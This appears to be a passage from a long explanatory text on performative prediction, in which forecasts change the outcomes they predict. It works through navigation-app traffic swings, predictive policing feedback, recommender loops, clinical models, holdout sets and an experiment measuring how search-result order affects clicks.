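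Even when all the assumptions hold, the penalised forecasts are at the wrong level, although their proportions are right. This matters little for ranking videos, but a bank needs the level to set interest rates. In the first section's example, where s was 4 and k was 0.5, plain retraining settles at a forecast of 8%, and 8% of borrowers default. With a penalty of δ = 0.5, the forecast would settle at 4%, but 6% of borrowers would default in every round.

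## Crowding, delays and several models at once

A bank that sets interest rates by the same formula every year may have a nearly constant k, but a navigation app's k grows with every new user who follows its advice. Forecasts that used to settle can then start to swing, even if the roads and the forecasting method stay the same.

### Two roads and a thousand drivers

Suppose a thousand drivers commute to the same town by two roads. Each road takes 20 minutes plus one minute for every 50 cars on it, so if the drivers split evenly, every trip takes 30 minutes. Some drivers follow an app that sends all its users to whichever road was faster yesterday, and the rest split evenly.

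With 10% adoption, 100 followers join 450 other drivers on the recommended road. That road takes 31 minutes and the other takes 29, so the next day the app recommends the other one, which becomes the slower road, and the switch repeats daily. With 80% adoption, the recommended road has 900 cars and the other has 100. The trips take 38 and 22 minutes, a difference of 16 minutes instead of 2.

The followers have longer trips because they are on the slower road every day. The other drivers average 30 minutes whatever the adoption rate. Across all thousand drivers, the average trip is 0.1 minutes longer than with an even split when adoption is 10%, and 6.4 minutes longer when it is 80%.

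In practice, fewer drivers would change roads to save one minute than to save ten. Suppose each road is the usual route of 500 drivers, who decide afresh every morning, and that for each minute of yesterday's difference, g of them switch from the slower road to the faster one. If yesterday's difference was d minutes, the faster road gains g × d cars and the slower one loses as many. The roads now differ by 2 × g × d cars, or g × d / 25 minutes, in the opposite direction:

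today's difference = −(g / 25) × yesterday's difference

This is the retraining equation with k = −g / 25, so the imbalance dies out only when g is below 25. If 50 drivers would switch per minute when everyone uses the app, g is 50 times the adoption share, so adoption must be below 50% for the imbalance to die out. The table shows what happens after a breakdown makes one road 4 minutes slower for a single day.

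| Adoption | k | Daily difference in minutes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.2 | 4, −0.8, 0.2, 0 | Dies out within days |
| 40% | −0.8 | 4, −3.2, 2.6, −2.0 | Dies out slowly |
| 50% | −1 | 4, −4, 4, −4 | Repeats forever |
| 60% | −1.2 | 4, −4.8, 5.8, −6.9 | Grows to 12 |
| 80% | −1.6 | 4, −6.4, 10.2, −16 | Grows to 16 |

The swings stop growing once yesterday's difference reaches 10 minutes, because every follower is then on the same road. From then on, they are the same as when the app sent everyone to the faster road. With 49% adoption, the 4-minute imbalance halves in about five weeks, while with 51% it grows for about seven weeks and then settles into a permanent daily swing of 10.2 minutes.

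Google Maps and Waze clearly change drivers' routes, but some game-theory models imply that they could not. In a Nash equilibrium, nobody can gain by changing only their own choice. In a correlated equilibrium, nobody can gain by ignoring the recommendation they received. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025) notes that the two coincide in congestion models where no single driver can affect traffic. Recommendations therefore could not change anyone's route in these models. To account for the apps' effect, the paper instead models drivers who use recommendations and learn over repeated trips.

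If drivers switched one at a time, each seeing the current travel times, they would end up evenly split between the two roads. The swings arise because hundreds of drivers respond at once to the same day-old figure.

### Simulations of three Italian cities

In *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) simulated traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome as more drivers followed navigation services. They combined GPS data and road networks with route recommendations from leading providers. As adoption rose, traffic and emissions became concentrated on fewer roads. At full adoption, routes were up to 14% less diverse than when drivers ignored the recommendations.

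Navigation services reduced carbon dioxide emissions when few drivers used them. Above a certain level of adoption, this benefit shrank, disappeared or reversed. That level depended on the city and the service, so the 50% limit in the two-road example is not an estimate for any real city. Cornacchia and colleagues found similar results in an abstract road network, which suggests that the effect does not depend on the layout of these three cities.

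These results support the claim that advice can help when few people use it and do harm when many do. However, they come from simulated drivers. Concentration on a few roads is also a different problem from daily swings between roads, since an app could send too many people down the same street every day.

### Splitting the advice and predicting the response

Sending half of the followers to each road would keep the two identical roads balanced at any level of adoption. If the roads differ, the app needs data on how much they differ. Suppose long-term roadworks add 4 minutes to road A. Both roads then take 32 minutes if 400 drivers use A and 600 use B. With 80% adoption, the app can produce this split by sending 300 followers to A and 500 to B, since 100 other drivers already use each road.

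The app needs at least 20% adoption to balance the roads this way. With 10%, A still takes 33 minutes and B takes 31, even if the app sends every follower to B. High adoption can therefore either balance traffic or destabilise it, depending on how the app distributes its advice.

The app could instead publish a forecast of how much slower A will be and let drivers choose. Here s is 4, because A would be 4 minutes slower if nobody reacted. With 80% adoption, k is −1.6. If the app starts with a forecast of zero and then always publishes yesterday's difference, the actual differences are 4, −2.4 and 7.8 minutes, and the swings keep growing. But a forecast of 4 / 2.6, or about 1.5 minutes, comes true. About 62 drivers leave A, and A ends up about 1.5 minutes slower than B.

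The app can estimate k with the two-update method that Hardt proposes. Raising the forecast from 0 to 4 lowered the outcome from 4 to −2.4, so k is −6.4 / 4, or −1.6. This estimate goes out of date as the app gains users. If the app still used its estimate of k from when adoption was 40%, it would forecast a difference of 2.2 minutes, and the actual difference would be 0.4 minutes. The forecast would be wrong, but it would not start a growing cycle, because the app would not be copying yesterday's result into today's forecast.

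Garjani, Cherukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Stability of Information-Based Routing in Dynamic Transportation Networks*, study what information to give drivers when traffic density and route choices change at the same time. They identify a class of density-based signals that guarantees a single stable equilibrium and keeps traffic flowing freely. In a numerical case study, they use this approach to design information that reduces total travel time while remaining credible, which matters because an app can't balance traffic if drivers don't believe it.

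### Populations that respond slowly or remember

The drivers in the table started from their usual road every morning. Suppose instead that those who switch stay on their new road until another difference leads them to move. Yesterday's imbalance then carries over, and switching corrects it:

today's difference = (1 − g / 25) × yesterday's difference

The limit on g is now 50 instead of 25, so the roads settle at any adoption below 100%. With 80% adoption, a 4-minute difference between the roads becomes −2.4 minutes, then 1.4, then −0.9. If the app's travel times are one day older, drivers keep leaving a road after enough of them have already left, so the limit on g falls back to 25 and adoption must again stay below 50%.

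The distribution map cannot represent such habits, because it takes no account of earlier models. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, replace it with a transition map, in which the new data depend on both the current model and the previous data. They use one number, ε, to limit the effect of each. Retraining converges to a unique equilibrium if

ε × (1 + β / γ) < 1

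where β and γ describe the loss, as before. For squared loss, β/γ is 1, so ε has to be below one half. Without memory, it only has to be below 1.

Their example shows why the limit is lower:

outcome = 1 + ε × last outcome + ε × forecast

Retraining sets the forecast equal to the last outcome, so each new forecast is 2ε times the previous one, plus 1. If ε is 0.4, forecasts that start at 1 rise to 1.8, 2.4 and 3.0, and approach 5. If ε is 0.6, they rise to 2.2, 3.6 and 5.4, and grow without limit.

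If an institution raised its forecast by one unit and kept it there, the outcome would rise by 0.6 in the first round, by another 0.36 in the second, and by 1.5 in total. The long-run k is therefore 1.5, but an institution that measured only the immediate effect would find a k of 0.6 and expect the loop to settle. In general, the long-run k is ε / (1 − ε), which exceeds 1 once ε is above one half.

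Waiting for the population to settle before each retraining would not prevent this growth, because each new model would then be subject to the full long-run effect. If ε is 1 or more, the data may never settle even if the model stays the same. For example, the data can alternate between two states.

Memory also weakens the guarantee that a stable model is close to an optimal one. Brown and colleagues define the optimal model as the one with the lowest loss after the population has fully adjusted to it. Their upper bound on the distance between the two models is 1 / (1 − ε) times the bound without memory, so it is twice as large when ε is one half.

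Delay alone does not always lower the threshold. Brown and colleagues also consider several equally large groups, the first of which responds to the current model, the second to the previous one, and so on. Retraining still settles if ε is below γ/β, the same condition as without memory, but convergence is slower with more groups. Delays can even help in a self-defeating loop. If half of the app's followers in the two-road example respond to yesterday's travel times and half to those from the day before, and they all start from their usual roads, the two groups' responses partly cancel and traffic settles at any adoption below 100%.

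Brown and colleagues simulated three such groups, each starting with a copy of the credit records from the earlier lending simulation. They compared retraining in every round with retraining only after all three groups had caught up. When feedback was weak or moderate, waiting required fewer retrainings but more rounds. Both methods reached high accuracy long before the models stopped changing, so a lender watching only accuracy could conclude too early that the loop had settled.

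The delays also affected who benefited. With moderate feedback, the fastest group received 2.4% more favourable predictions than the slowest over the first ten rounds when the lender retrained every round, and 2.1% more when it waited. Brown and colleagues saw no clear fairness advantage from waiting in this simulation, although they had expected one.

### Several firms, one population

If several apps serve the same roads, each one's forecasts affect the others' data. Suppose five apps each have 12% of drivers and all publish yesterday's travel times. Even if they share no software, together they have the same effect as one app with 60% adoption, because they respond to the same roads in the same way. A developer who measured only their own app's influence would find a k of −0.24 and conclude that its forecasts were harmless, but the combined k is −1.2, so the swings grow.

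Narang, Faulkner and colleagues (2022), in *Multiplayer Performative Prediction*, give a general condition for such cases. They calculate εβ/γ for each firm, where ε now measures how far that firm's data can shift when any firm's model changes. They square these numbers, add them up and take the square root. If the result is below 1, there is exactly one stable equilibrium, and repeated retraining by all the firms reaches it. For equal-sized apps with straight-line feedback, this means the sum of their ks must lie between −1 and 1. When this condition fails, a stable equilibrium may not exist. For example, if the ks add up to exactly 1 and s is not zero, no common forecast can come true.

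In a stable equilibrium, each firm's model is the best fit to the data that all the models produce together. In a Nash equilibrium, each firm also takes into account how changing its own model would change the data. A firm in a stable equilibrium may therefore still gain by switching to a model that shifts the data in its favor.

Splitting a market between firms reduces this incentive but doesn't change the threshold for instability. In the earlier coin example, the optimal forecast was 83.3% for an event that happened 76.7% of the time. If five forecasters each have a fifth of the influence, they all forecast 76.3% in the Nash equilibrium, and the event happens 75.3% of the time. Each would receive the full penalty for an exaggerated forecast but could move the outcome only a fifth as far.

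### From swings to chaos

*Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) studies forecasters whose combined predictions push an outcome in the opposite direction. Its motivating example is hedge funds predicting the same price, where each fund's influence depends on its capital. Each forecaster divides a total weight of 1 among the features it uses. After each round, it shifts weight towards features that would have reduced its error. The learning rate sets the size of the shift.

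For a given amount of total influence, the forecasters converge to the stable point if their learning rates are low enough and some technical conditions hold. In this model, the stable point also has the lowest total error. But Piliouras and Yu prove that for any fixed learning rate shared by all the forecasters, there is a level of total influence beyond which the system can become chaotic. They call this level the carrying capacity. This limit applies whether the influence comes from a few large forecasters or many small ones, so new entrants can push a stable system past it even if every forecaster has a low learning rate.

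Piliouras and Yu's simulated example has two features, and the stable weight on the first is 70%. With a learning rate of 0.05, small departures from 70% die out only if total influence is below about 8.5, and they set it to 14. Starting from 20%, their formula gives weights of 99.8%, 84%, 39%, 98%, 47%, 96% and 34%, without settling into a regular cycle. Starting from 20.1% gives almost the same weights at first, but after 15 rounds the weight is 46% instead of 37%. Predicting the forecasters' behaviour far ahead would therefore require impossibly precise knowledge of where they started. With total influence still at 14, small departures from 70% would die out if the learning rate were below about 0.032.

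The proof of chaos assumes linear influence, two features and forecasters who all start with the same weights. It shows that chaos is possible in a simple system but doesn't establish how common it is among real forecasters. In simulations, the chaos persisted when the forecasters had only noisy estimates of their errors.

Gradually reducing the learning rate gives a guarantee that holds for any number of forecasters. Farina and Perdomo (2026) analyse "no-regret" learning in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*. Regret is how much worse a forecaster did than the best single model would have done on the same data. In the two-road example with 80% adoption, followers average 38 minutes, but someone who took the same road every day would have averaged 30 over the same period, so the app's regret is 8 minutes per trip. An app that adjusts the share of followers it sends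 to each road, in steps that shrink over time, moves towards an even split, and its average regret falls towards zero.

Farina and Perdomo prove that if every firm learns in this way, the collection of all their past models becomes stable on average. No firm could have done much better on the recorded data by using one fixed model throughout. This holds no matter how strongly people react, even if their reactions change abruptly or depend on the whole history of models.

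The guarantee covers only the average over all rounds, so the models in use may still change from day to day. To reproduce the stable mixture, competing firms would have to agree on one past day, chosen at random, and all redeploy their models from that day. The guarantee can also take a long time to become useful. With ordinary gradient descent on a convex loss, the bound on average regret shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many rounds. By then the steps are small, so an app that learns this way would be slow to redirect drivers when new roadworks begin.

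## When predictions shape the evidence used to judge them

An institution usually judges a model by comparing the model's forecasts with recorded outcomes. But the model can affect which outcomes get recorded, as when police find crimes mainly where their software sends them. It can also lead people to change the outcomes, as when a doctor treats a patient because of a risk score. These effects may make a harmful model look accurate and a useful one look worse the more it helps.

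### Patrols and the crimes they find

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to suggest where officers should patrol. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn of coloured balls. In the simplest version, one officer covers two districts, A and B. The urn holds a red ball for every recorded crime in A and a black ball for every recorded crime in B. Each day, the colour of a randomly drawn ball determines which district the officer visits, and the ball goes back in the urn. If the officer finds a crime, the urn gains another ball of that colour. Crimes in the other district add no balls that day.

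Suppose a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in either district, but the urn starts with six red balls and four black ones. The officer goes to A with probability 60%, so the chance of a new record is 6% for A and 4% for B. On average, the new records repeat the 60:40 split of the old ones, so they don't move it towards the correct 50:50. If the forecast is A's share of past records and the outcome is its share of new ones, s is 0 and k is 1, so every split is a fixed point.

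In the long run, the split settles at a random value that depends on the starting balls and early luck. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely. If it starts with six red and four black, A's long-run share averages 60%, with a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. With 60 red and 40 black, the average is the same but the standard deviation is only 5 points. A longer history of uneven records therefore makes the error more persistent.

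If the crime rates differ, all the patrols eventually go to the district with the higher rate. Ensign and colleagues show that this happens even when the rates are as close as 10% in A and 11% in B. When patrols start evenly split, B gets 52.4% of the new records, which is its true share of the crime. But the next patrols are divided in proportion to the records, so B then has more patrols as well as more crimes per patrol, and its share keeps rising. The reaction curve meets the diagonal only at 0% and 100%. For B's share, k is 1.1 near 0%, so the share moves away from 0%, and about 0.91 near 100%, so the share settles at 100%.

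With rates this close, the process is extremely slow. Ignoring chance, B's records would have to grow about 86-fold to raise its share from 50% to 60%. Software that discards old records reaches that share sooner because each new record has more weight.

Ensign and colleagues simulated an urn of this kind with data from Oakland, California, letting old records gradually drop out. The district with the most past incidents had 609, and the next had 379. Based on estimates of actual drug use, 56.7% of the patrols should have gone to the first district, but the simulation eventually sent all of them there. They also simulated a year of patrols 300 times with the method behind PredPol, a commercial program. The results varied widely and did not settle at the correct share.

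Residents also report crimes, regardless of where the officer is. Because these reports don't depend on the forecast, they prevent the complete runaway. If reports and discoveries have equal weight, the urn formula sends about 60% of patrols to the first Oakland district, still more than 56.7%. This assumes that residents report crime at its true rate everywhere, however often they see police.

### Correcting for where the patrols went

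The proposed correction is to discard some records of the crimes that officers discover. Police keep each record with a probability equal to the share of patrols that go to the other district. Suppose a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in either district, and 90% of patrols go to A. With one patrol a day for 1,000 days, 900 patrols find an average of 90 crimes in A and 100 patrols find an average of 10 in B. Police keep, on average, a tenth of A's records and nine-tenths of B's, which leaves nine for each district.

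With this filter, the simulated urn settled near the correct shares, and the PredPol method fluctuated around them. Police could apply the filter to the data they feed into a program without changing the program. In the example, however, it throws away 82 of the 100 records. A method from survey statistics avoids this by keeping every record and giving more weight to those from places that few patrols visited.

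Neither method can recover information about a district that gets no patrols. Both also require that officers record crime in proportion to its true rate. If officers on patrol make arrests for drug possession in one district and ignore it in the other, the corrected records will still show more crime in the first. Ensign and colleagues warn that the correction may fail in such cases. Their model also leaves out deterrence, so patrols find crime but never prevent it.

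### Videos that nobody sees

A recommender system has the same problem with items it doesn't show. Suppose a video platform has shown two videos five times each, and the first got one click while the second got none. In the long run, viewers would click on the first 10% of the time and the second 12% of the time. If the platform always shows the video with the higher recorded click rate, it now shows only the first. That video's recorded rate falls from 20% towards 10%, but the second video's rate stays at zero. The platform ends up with an accurate forecast for the first video and no data to reveal its mistake about the second.

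Groups of users can also disappear from the data. Fybish and Susnjak describe loops in which a population shrinks from one round of training to the next and may eventually vanish. For example, if older viewers dislike a platform's suggestions and leave, the next model has fewer records of what they enjoy. The platform's average accuracy may rise because it no longer includes the people the platform served badly.

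Recommendations can also change what people like. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) simulated a user who saw five of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. Clicking a displayed item changed the user's interest in it by a small amount, and not clicking changed it by the same amount in the opposite direction. Of the five recommendation methods, all except random selection quickly narrowed their choices to the five items whose clicks raised interest the most.

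A platform can keep learning about neglected items by adding a bonus to their scores. Jiang and colleagues tested a standard method that first shows every item once and then gives larger bonuses to items it has shown less often. After 1,000 steps, an item shown five times has a bonus of about 2, which is higher than any possible click rate, so the platform will show it again. With a large catalogue, this method slowed the change in users' interests more than the other learning method they tested.

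Adding a little randomness to a recommender that already knew the user's interests sped up the change in those interests, because the random choices uncovered items that reinforced interest more strongly. More randomness slowed the change, but even purely random recommendations still caused some. Random recommendations can therefore show a platform how people react to unfamiliar videos, but not what they would have liked if they had never used the platform. The simulation had only one user and treated the items as independent, and Jiang and colleagues note that a real platform can't observe interests directly.

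### Accurate forecasts that harm patients

Hospitals often judge a model by how well it separates patients with different outcomes. The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. For a survival model, the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

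Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, imagine a cancer centre that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients near the end of life because of its side effects. It reserves the treatment for patients with the best forecasts of six-month survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse forecasts, so they do not get it. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, and in this example slow-growing ones do not respond at all, so the centre withholds radiotherapy from the patients it would help.

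Suppose the centre has 100 patients of each type, and 80 of those with slow-growing tumours survive with or without treatment. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive with treatment and 10 without. When everyone receives radiotherapy, the model's AUC is 0.71. Once the centre follows the model, 30 more patients die, and the AUC rises to 0.85. Survival stays at 80% for slow-growing tumours but falls from 40% to 10% for fast-growing ones, so the forecasts separate survivors from non-survivors better.

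A calibration check would reveal the change at first, because the model forecasts 40% survival for a group in which only 10% now survive. After retraining, the model forecasts 10%, the centre keeps withholding treatment, and 10% survive, so the check no longer detects a problem. The model is now performatively stable, and its average squared error is 0.125, lower than the original model's 0.20 when everyone received treatment. New records no longer show that 40% could survive with radiotherapy, because nobody with a fast-growing tumour receives it.

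Van Amsterdam and colleagues also ran numerical experiments and found that such cases do not require unusually strong treatment effects. In some, the AUC rose by more than 0.1 while patients did worse. They mention the Manchester score as a real example of treatment decisions based on a poor outlook. Doctors use it to avoid overtreating patients with small cell lung cancer. Fybish and Susnjak give the example of models that predict death in hospital, where a high predicted risk can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment. Whether these practices cause harm depends on whether the treatment would have worked, which forecast accuracy doesn't measure.

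### Successful alerts that retraining switches off

When a forecast leads to more treatment instead of less, the same loop can make a helpful model useless. Suppose a hospital's model sends an alert whenever a patient's forecast risk of a serious complication is 20% or more. For one type of patient the risk is 30%, but nurses who receive the alert reduce it to 10%. The hospital then retrains the model on its recent records, in which 10% of these patients had complications. The new model forecasts 10% and sends no alert, so the risk returns to 30%. When the model is retrained again, it forecasts 30% and the alerts resume.

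If treatment increases gradually with the forecast, repeated retraining may instead lead to a stable forecast. In *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) consider a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it, and a retrained model whose forecast settles at 30%. This happens, for example, if doctors treat half of such patients when the forecast is 30%, and proportionally more when it is higher. The forecast is then correct, but it leads to too little treatment. If the model reported the untreated risk of 50%, doctors would treat five in six of these patients, and only about 17% would become ill.

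Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated this problem in intensive care, using 130,000 admissions to two American hospital systems. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* describes the three scenarios. In the first, a hospital acts on the predictions of a model that predicts deaths, then retrains the model. The researchers set the model to catch 90% of deaths and measured its specificity, the share of survivors for whom it raises no alarm. After one retraining, specificity fell by 9% to 39%, depending on how often doctors followed the model and how well their interventions worked.

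In the second scenario, the hospital first used a model that predicts kidney injury. Preventing a kidney injury can also prevent a death, so the records no longer showed the original link between patients' condition and their deaths. A mortality model trained on these records lost 8% to 15% in specificity. In the third scenario, the hospital used both models at once, and each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. The researchers chose the treatment effects themselves, so these figures do not measure losses in a working hospital. They found no updating method that worked in every situation, and they recommend that hospitals record whether a prediction influenced each patient's care.

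Scotland's health service faces this problem with SPARRA, a score that predicts emergency hospital admissions. General practitioners already see scores from the third version and may act on them. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* describes this as a difficulty in introducing the fourth version, because the doctors' actions may have changed the outcomes in the data.

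Retraining can still help. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, retraining every six months raised the average AUC from 0.875 to 0.893 over six simulated years. The original model deteriorated mainly between 2020 and 2022, during the Covid-19 pandemic. A hospital whose model becomes less accurate therefore needs to know why before it retrains the model.

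### What accuracy after deployment can show

A fall in accuracy is not enough to identify its cause, just as the rise in the bank's defaults was not. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* cites a study of four models and 1.83 million records in which performance declined over two and a half years because patients' characteristics shifted, but a successful alert could cause the same decline.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that in a simple setting, a hospital can tell whether the model helped from the direction of the change in AUC, provided it knows its previous treatment policy. The setting has two groups of patients, whose sizes stay the same. The hospital previously treated either everyone or no one, and it now treats only one of the groups.

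| Treatment before the model | Who receives treatment now | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No one | Patients at high risk | Harm | Benefit |
| Everyone | Patients at high risk | Benefit | Harm |
| No one | Patients expected to do well | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone | Patients expected to do well | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy example belongs in the last row. The complication alert belongs in the first, because it lowers the high-risk group's risk and so makes the groups harder to tell apart. A hospital that withdrew the alert because its AUC had fallen would be withdrawing an alert that worked. Hospitals have more than two kinds of patient and have rarely treated them all alike, and researchers have not extended the table to such cases.

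In the same setting, calibration gives a different kind of evidence. If a model is well calibrated both on the old records and after deployment, it has not changed any outcomes. Either patients are treated as before, or the change in treatment makes no difference to them. Perfect calibration after deployment is therefore a bad sign for a hospital that bought the model to improve care. If the calibration changes, something has affected the outcomes, but the hospital still has to find out whether it was the model and whether patients are better off.

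Van Amsterdam and colleagues criticise American and European drug regulators for guidance that calls mainly for monitoring predictive performance. They recommend tracking treatment decisions and patients' outcomes instead. Comparing outcomes before and after deployment can mislead, because other policies may have changed at the same time. They consider the best test a trial that gives the model to a randomly chosen group of caregivers and compares their patients' outcomes with those of caregivers without it. In the radiotherapy example, 10 of every 100 patients with fast-growing tumours would survive if their caregivers had the model, compared with 40 without it.

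### Held-out groups

A trial shows whether a model helps, but the hospital still needs sound data to train the next version. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose a holdout set, a randomly chosen group of patients whose doctors receive no risk scores. These patients get the usual care, and the hospital trains the next model only on their outcomes. In the complication example, 30% of these patients have complications, so the new model forecasts 30% and the alerts continue.

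Patients who received a score but no treatment cannot replace the holdout set. Doctors decide whom to treat partly by what they see at the bedside, so the patients they leave untreated tend to be healthier than others with the same score. A model trained on these untreated patients would underestimate the risk.

The size of the held-out group is a compromise between the harm to its members and the risk of a misleading result. Suppose the hospital has 1,000 patients of this type each year and retrains the model annually. Each held-out patient has a 30% risk of complications instead of 10%, so a larger group means more complications. But if the group is too small, by chance fewer than 20% of its members may have complications, and the retrained model then stops alerting for everyone else for a year.

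| Patients held out | Extra complications among them | Chance of losing the alert | Expected extra complications in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 15% | 32 |
| 50 | 10 | 4% | 18 |
| 100 | 20 | 1% | 22 |

Of these three sizes, 50 is best. Ordinary retraining, which turns the alert off every second year, causes 100 extra complications a year on average. Keeping the original model causes none, but only as long as the patients and their usual care stay the same.

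Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove a more general result for populations that change over time. With a well-chosen holdout set, the total cost grows no faster than the population raised to the power 2/3, so a population 1,000 times larger raises this limit by a factor of only 100. If a method's forecasts stay biased, its total cost grows in proportion to the population, so the holdout set has the lower total cost for large populations. The proof assumes, among other things, that more accurate scores lead to better outcomes, which is not true of the radiotherapy model.

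Random patrols can serve the same purpose for the police. In the urn with equal crime rates, suppose the police choose the district at random for 10% of patrols and use the records to assign the rest. A's share of new records is then 5% plus 0.9 times its share of the old ones, so k falls from 1 to 0.9 and the split approaches 50:50. If the crime rates are 10% in A and 11% in B, B would still end up with about 68% of the patrols but only 52.4% of the crime. To estimate the rates correctly, the police would have to use only the records from the random patrols, or weight the rest to account for how often officers went to each district.

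### Who bears the cost

Like the bank's trial deployments, these methods all make some people worse off, at least in expectation, to improve decisions about others. A platform that explores will show some viewers a worse video. Random patrols expose residents to police attention that the records gave no reason for. In medicine, the harm can be a preventable illness. The ASPRE score, for example, estimates the risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, and helps doctors decide who should take aspirin to prevent it. Women in a holdout set would go without the score, and some who needed aspirin would not get it.

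*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) argues that retraining a model without a holdout set also harms patients. QRISK3, a British score for the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, leads doctors to prescribe statins, which lower that risk. Ordinary retraining would therefore make the score underestimate risk, as with the complication alerts. This would harm the whole population, whereas a holdout set limits the harm to a small group.

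A holdout set resembles the control group in a clinical trial, and a hospital that chooses the set at random can also use it to test whether the score improves outcomes. But researchers normally run a trial because they don't know whether a treatment works, whereas a hospital that withholds a score it considers useful already expects the held-out patients to do worse. Those patients can still have any treatment available to other patients, but they and their doctors have to choose without the score.

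Chislett and colleagues compare three ways to choose the holdout set, the patients who go without the score. A random sample represents the population best, but asking its members for consent would probably make it less representative, since some would refuse. Choosing whole hospitals or regions lets each doctor treat all patients alike, but it creates a "postcode lottery" of care, and the chosen places may differ from the rest of the country. Volunteers keep control over their care, but some groups volunteer more than others. Those groups would bear more of the risk, and the next model would be less accurate for everyone else. Chislett and colleagues say that even a holdout set of volunteers may be unjustifiable if going without the score could seriously harm them.

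## Measuring how strongly AI advice moves people

Whether a loop settles depends on k. A forecast can match the outcome because it caused it or because the outcome would have happened anyway, so accuracy records don't show how large k is. Estimating k requires comparing what people do under different forecasts.

### Performative power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a measure of a firm's overall influence. Performative power is how far a firm can change people's behaviour or data by changing its algorithm:

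P = max over f of { average over u of E[distance(z(u), z_f(u))] }

Here u is a person, z(u) is that person's data under the current algorithm, and z_f(u) is what the data would be if the firm switched to algorithm f. The investigator chooses a distance measure that suits the question. E is the average over random variation, and the maximum covers all the algorithms the firm could deploy.

Suppose an investigator wants to measure a video platform's power over how long people watch political videos. The distance is the change in each viewer's daily minutes, whether up or down. The platform could change its algorithm in two ways. One would add 4 minutes for every viewer, and the other would add 10 minutes for half of the viewers and take 10 away from the rest. The second would leave the average viewing time unchanged but move every viewer by 10 minutes, so the platform's performative power is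 10 minutes per day.

Power depends on both k and how far the firm can change its forecasts. If each extra minute in the forecast adds half a minute of viewing, k is 0.5. A firm that can raise or lower its forecasts by up to 20 minutes has a power of 10, while one that can change them by up to 2 minutes has a power of 1.

Nobody can test every algorithm a firm might deploy, but the measured effect of any one change gives a lower limit on the firm's power. Hardt and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study of search advertising. An advertisement received about 0.023 clicks per display in the second position and 0.0048 more in the top position, an increase of 21%. The search engine's power over these clicks is therefore at least 0.0048 per search, assuming that the advertisements one person sees do not affect what another person clicks.

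Hardt and colleagues also prove that a firm with little power can gain little accuracy by steering. In a simple market model, they show that competition between two firms offering equally good services can leave both with no power. But firms that each have little power can still produce strong feedback together. In the earlier example, each of the five navigation apps had a k of only −0.24, yet together they made traffic swing more and more widely.

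Measured power also doesn't depend on whether the influence is harmful. A platform that moves viewers from fraudulent medical advice to reliable advice has the same measured power as one that moves them the other way.

### An experiment on search results

*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured how much the order of search results affects clicks. The experiment was based on an antitrust case in which the European Commission fined Google's parent company, Alphabet, €2.42 billion in 2017 for moving rival price-comparison services down the search results while showing its own service in prominent boxes. The case depended partly on how many clicks a website loses when it moves down the page.

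The researchers could not change Google's algorithm, so they wrote a browser extension that rearranged the page on each participant's computer. When a participant searched, the extension hid the page, chose an arrangement at random and displayed it. This took about 40 milliseconds, too little time to notice. For some searches, the extension kept Google's order. For others, it swapped two of the top three results, hid the shopping boxes, hid both the boxes and the top advertisements, or hid both and swapped the first two results. Participants who repeated a search saw the same arrangement. The extension recorded the position of each click but not the search terms or the websites.

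Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 participants made 56,971 clicks. The researchers kept 45,625 of them after dropping each person's first four days and any pages where the extension could not reliably identify the results. Almost 99% of the clicks were on Google. The first ordinary result received 43% of clicks in Google's own order and 24% when the extension moved it down one place.

| Change to the page | Searches included | Share of its clicks the first result lost |
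|---|---|---|
| Down one place | All | 44% |
| Down two places | All | About 63% |
| Shopping box added | Those with a box | 23% |
| Advertisements and box added | Those with a box | 44% |
| Down one place, box added | Those with a box | 53% |
| Down one place, advertisements and box added | Those with a box | 66% |

Google normally showed a shopping box for only 3.2% of the recorded events. The extension could hide boxes but not create them, so the researchers estimated the effect of adding a box by comparing normal pages with pages where they had hidden it.

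Whichever result the extension placed first received the most clicks on average. A search engine that retrained on these clicks would therefore tend to keep its existing order, which makes each order close to performatively stable. The clicks still contained some information about quality, since Google's preferred result received more clicks in first place than the other results did when the extension put them there.

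The researchers recruited participants personally or by email, so the sample does not represent all search users. However, the Commission had reported a similar loss in Britain for a drop of two places. A sample of about 600 searches on Bing suggested a larger effect, but with a wide margin of error.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues estimate Google's influence on a website's total traffic by multiplying the effect of position by Google's reach. Suppose 80% of a price-comparison site's traffic comes through Google, and 70% of that arrives while the site is one of the top two results. They take the 66% loss from the table and reduce it by a fifth to be cautious, which gives 53%. Google can then redirect about 30% of the site's traffic (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53).

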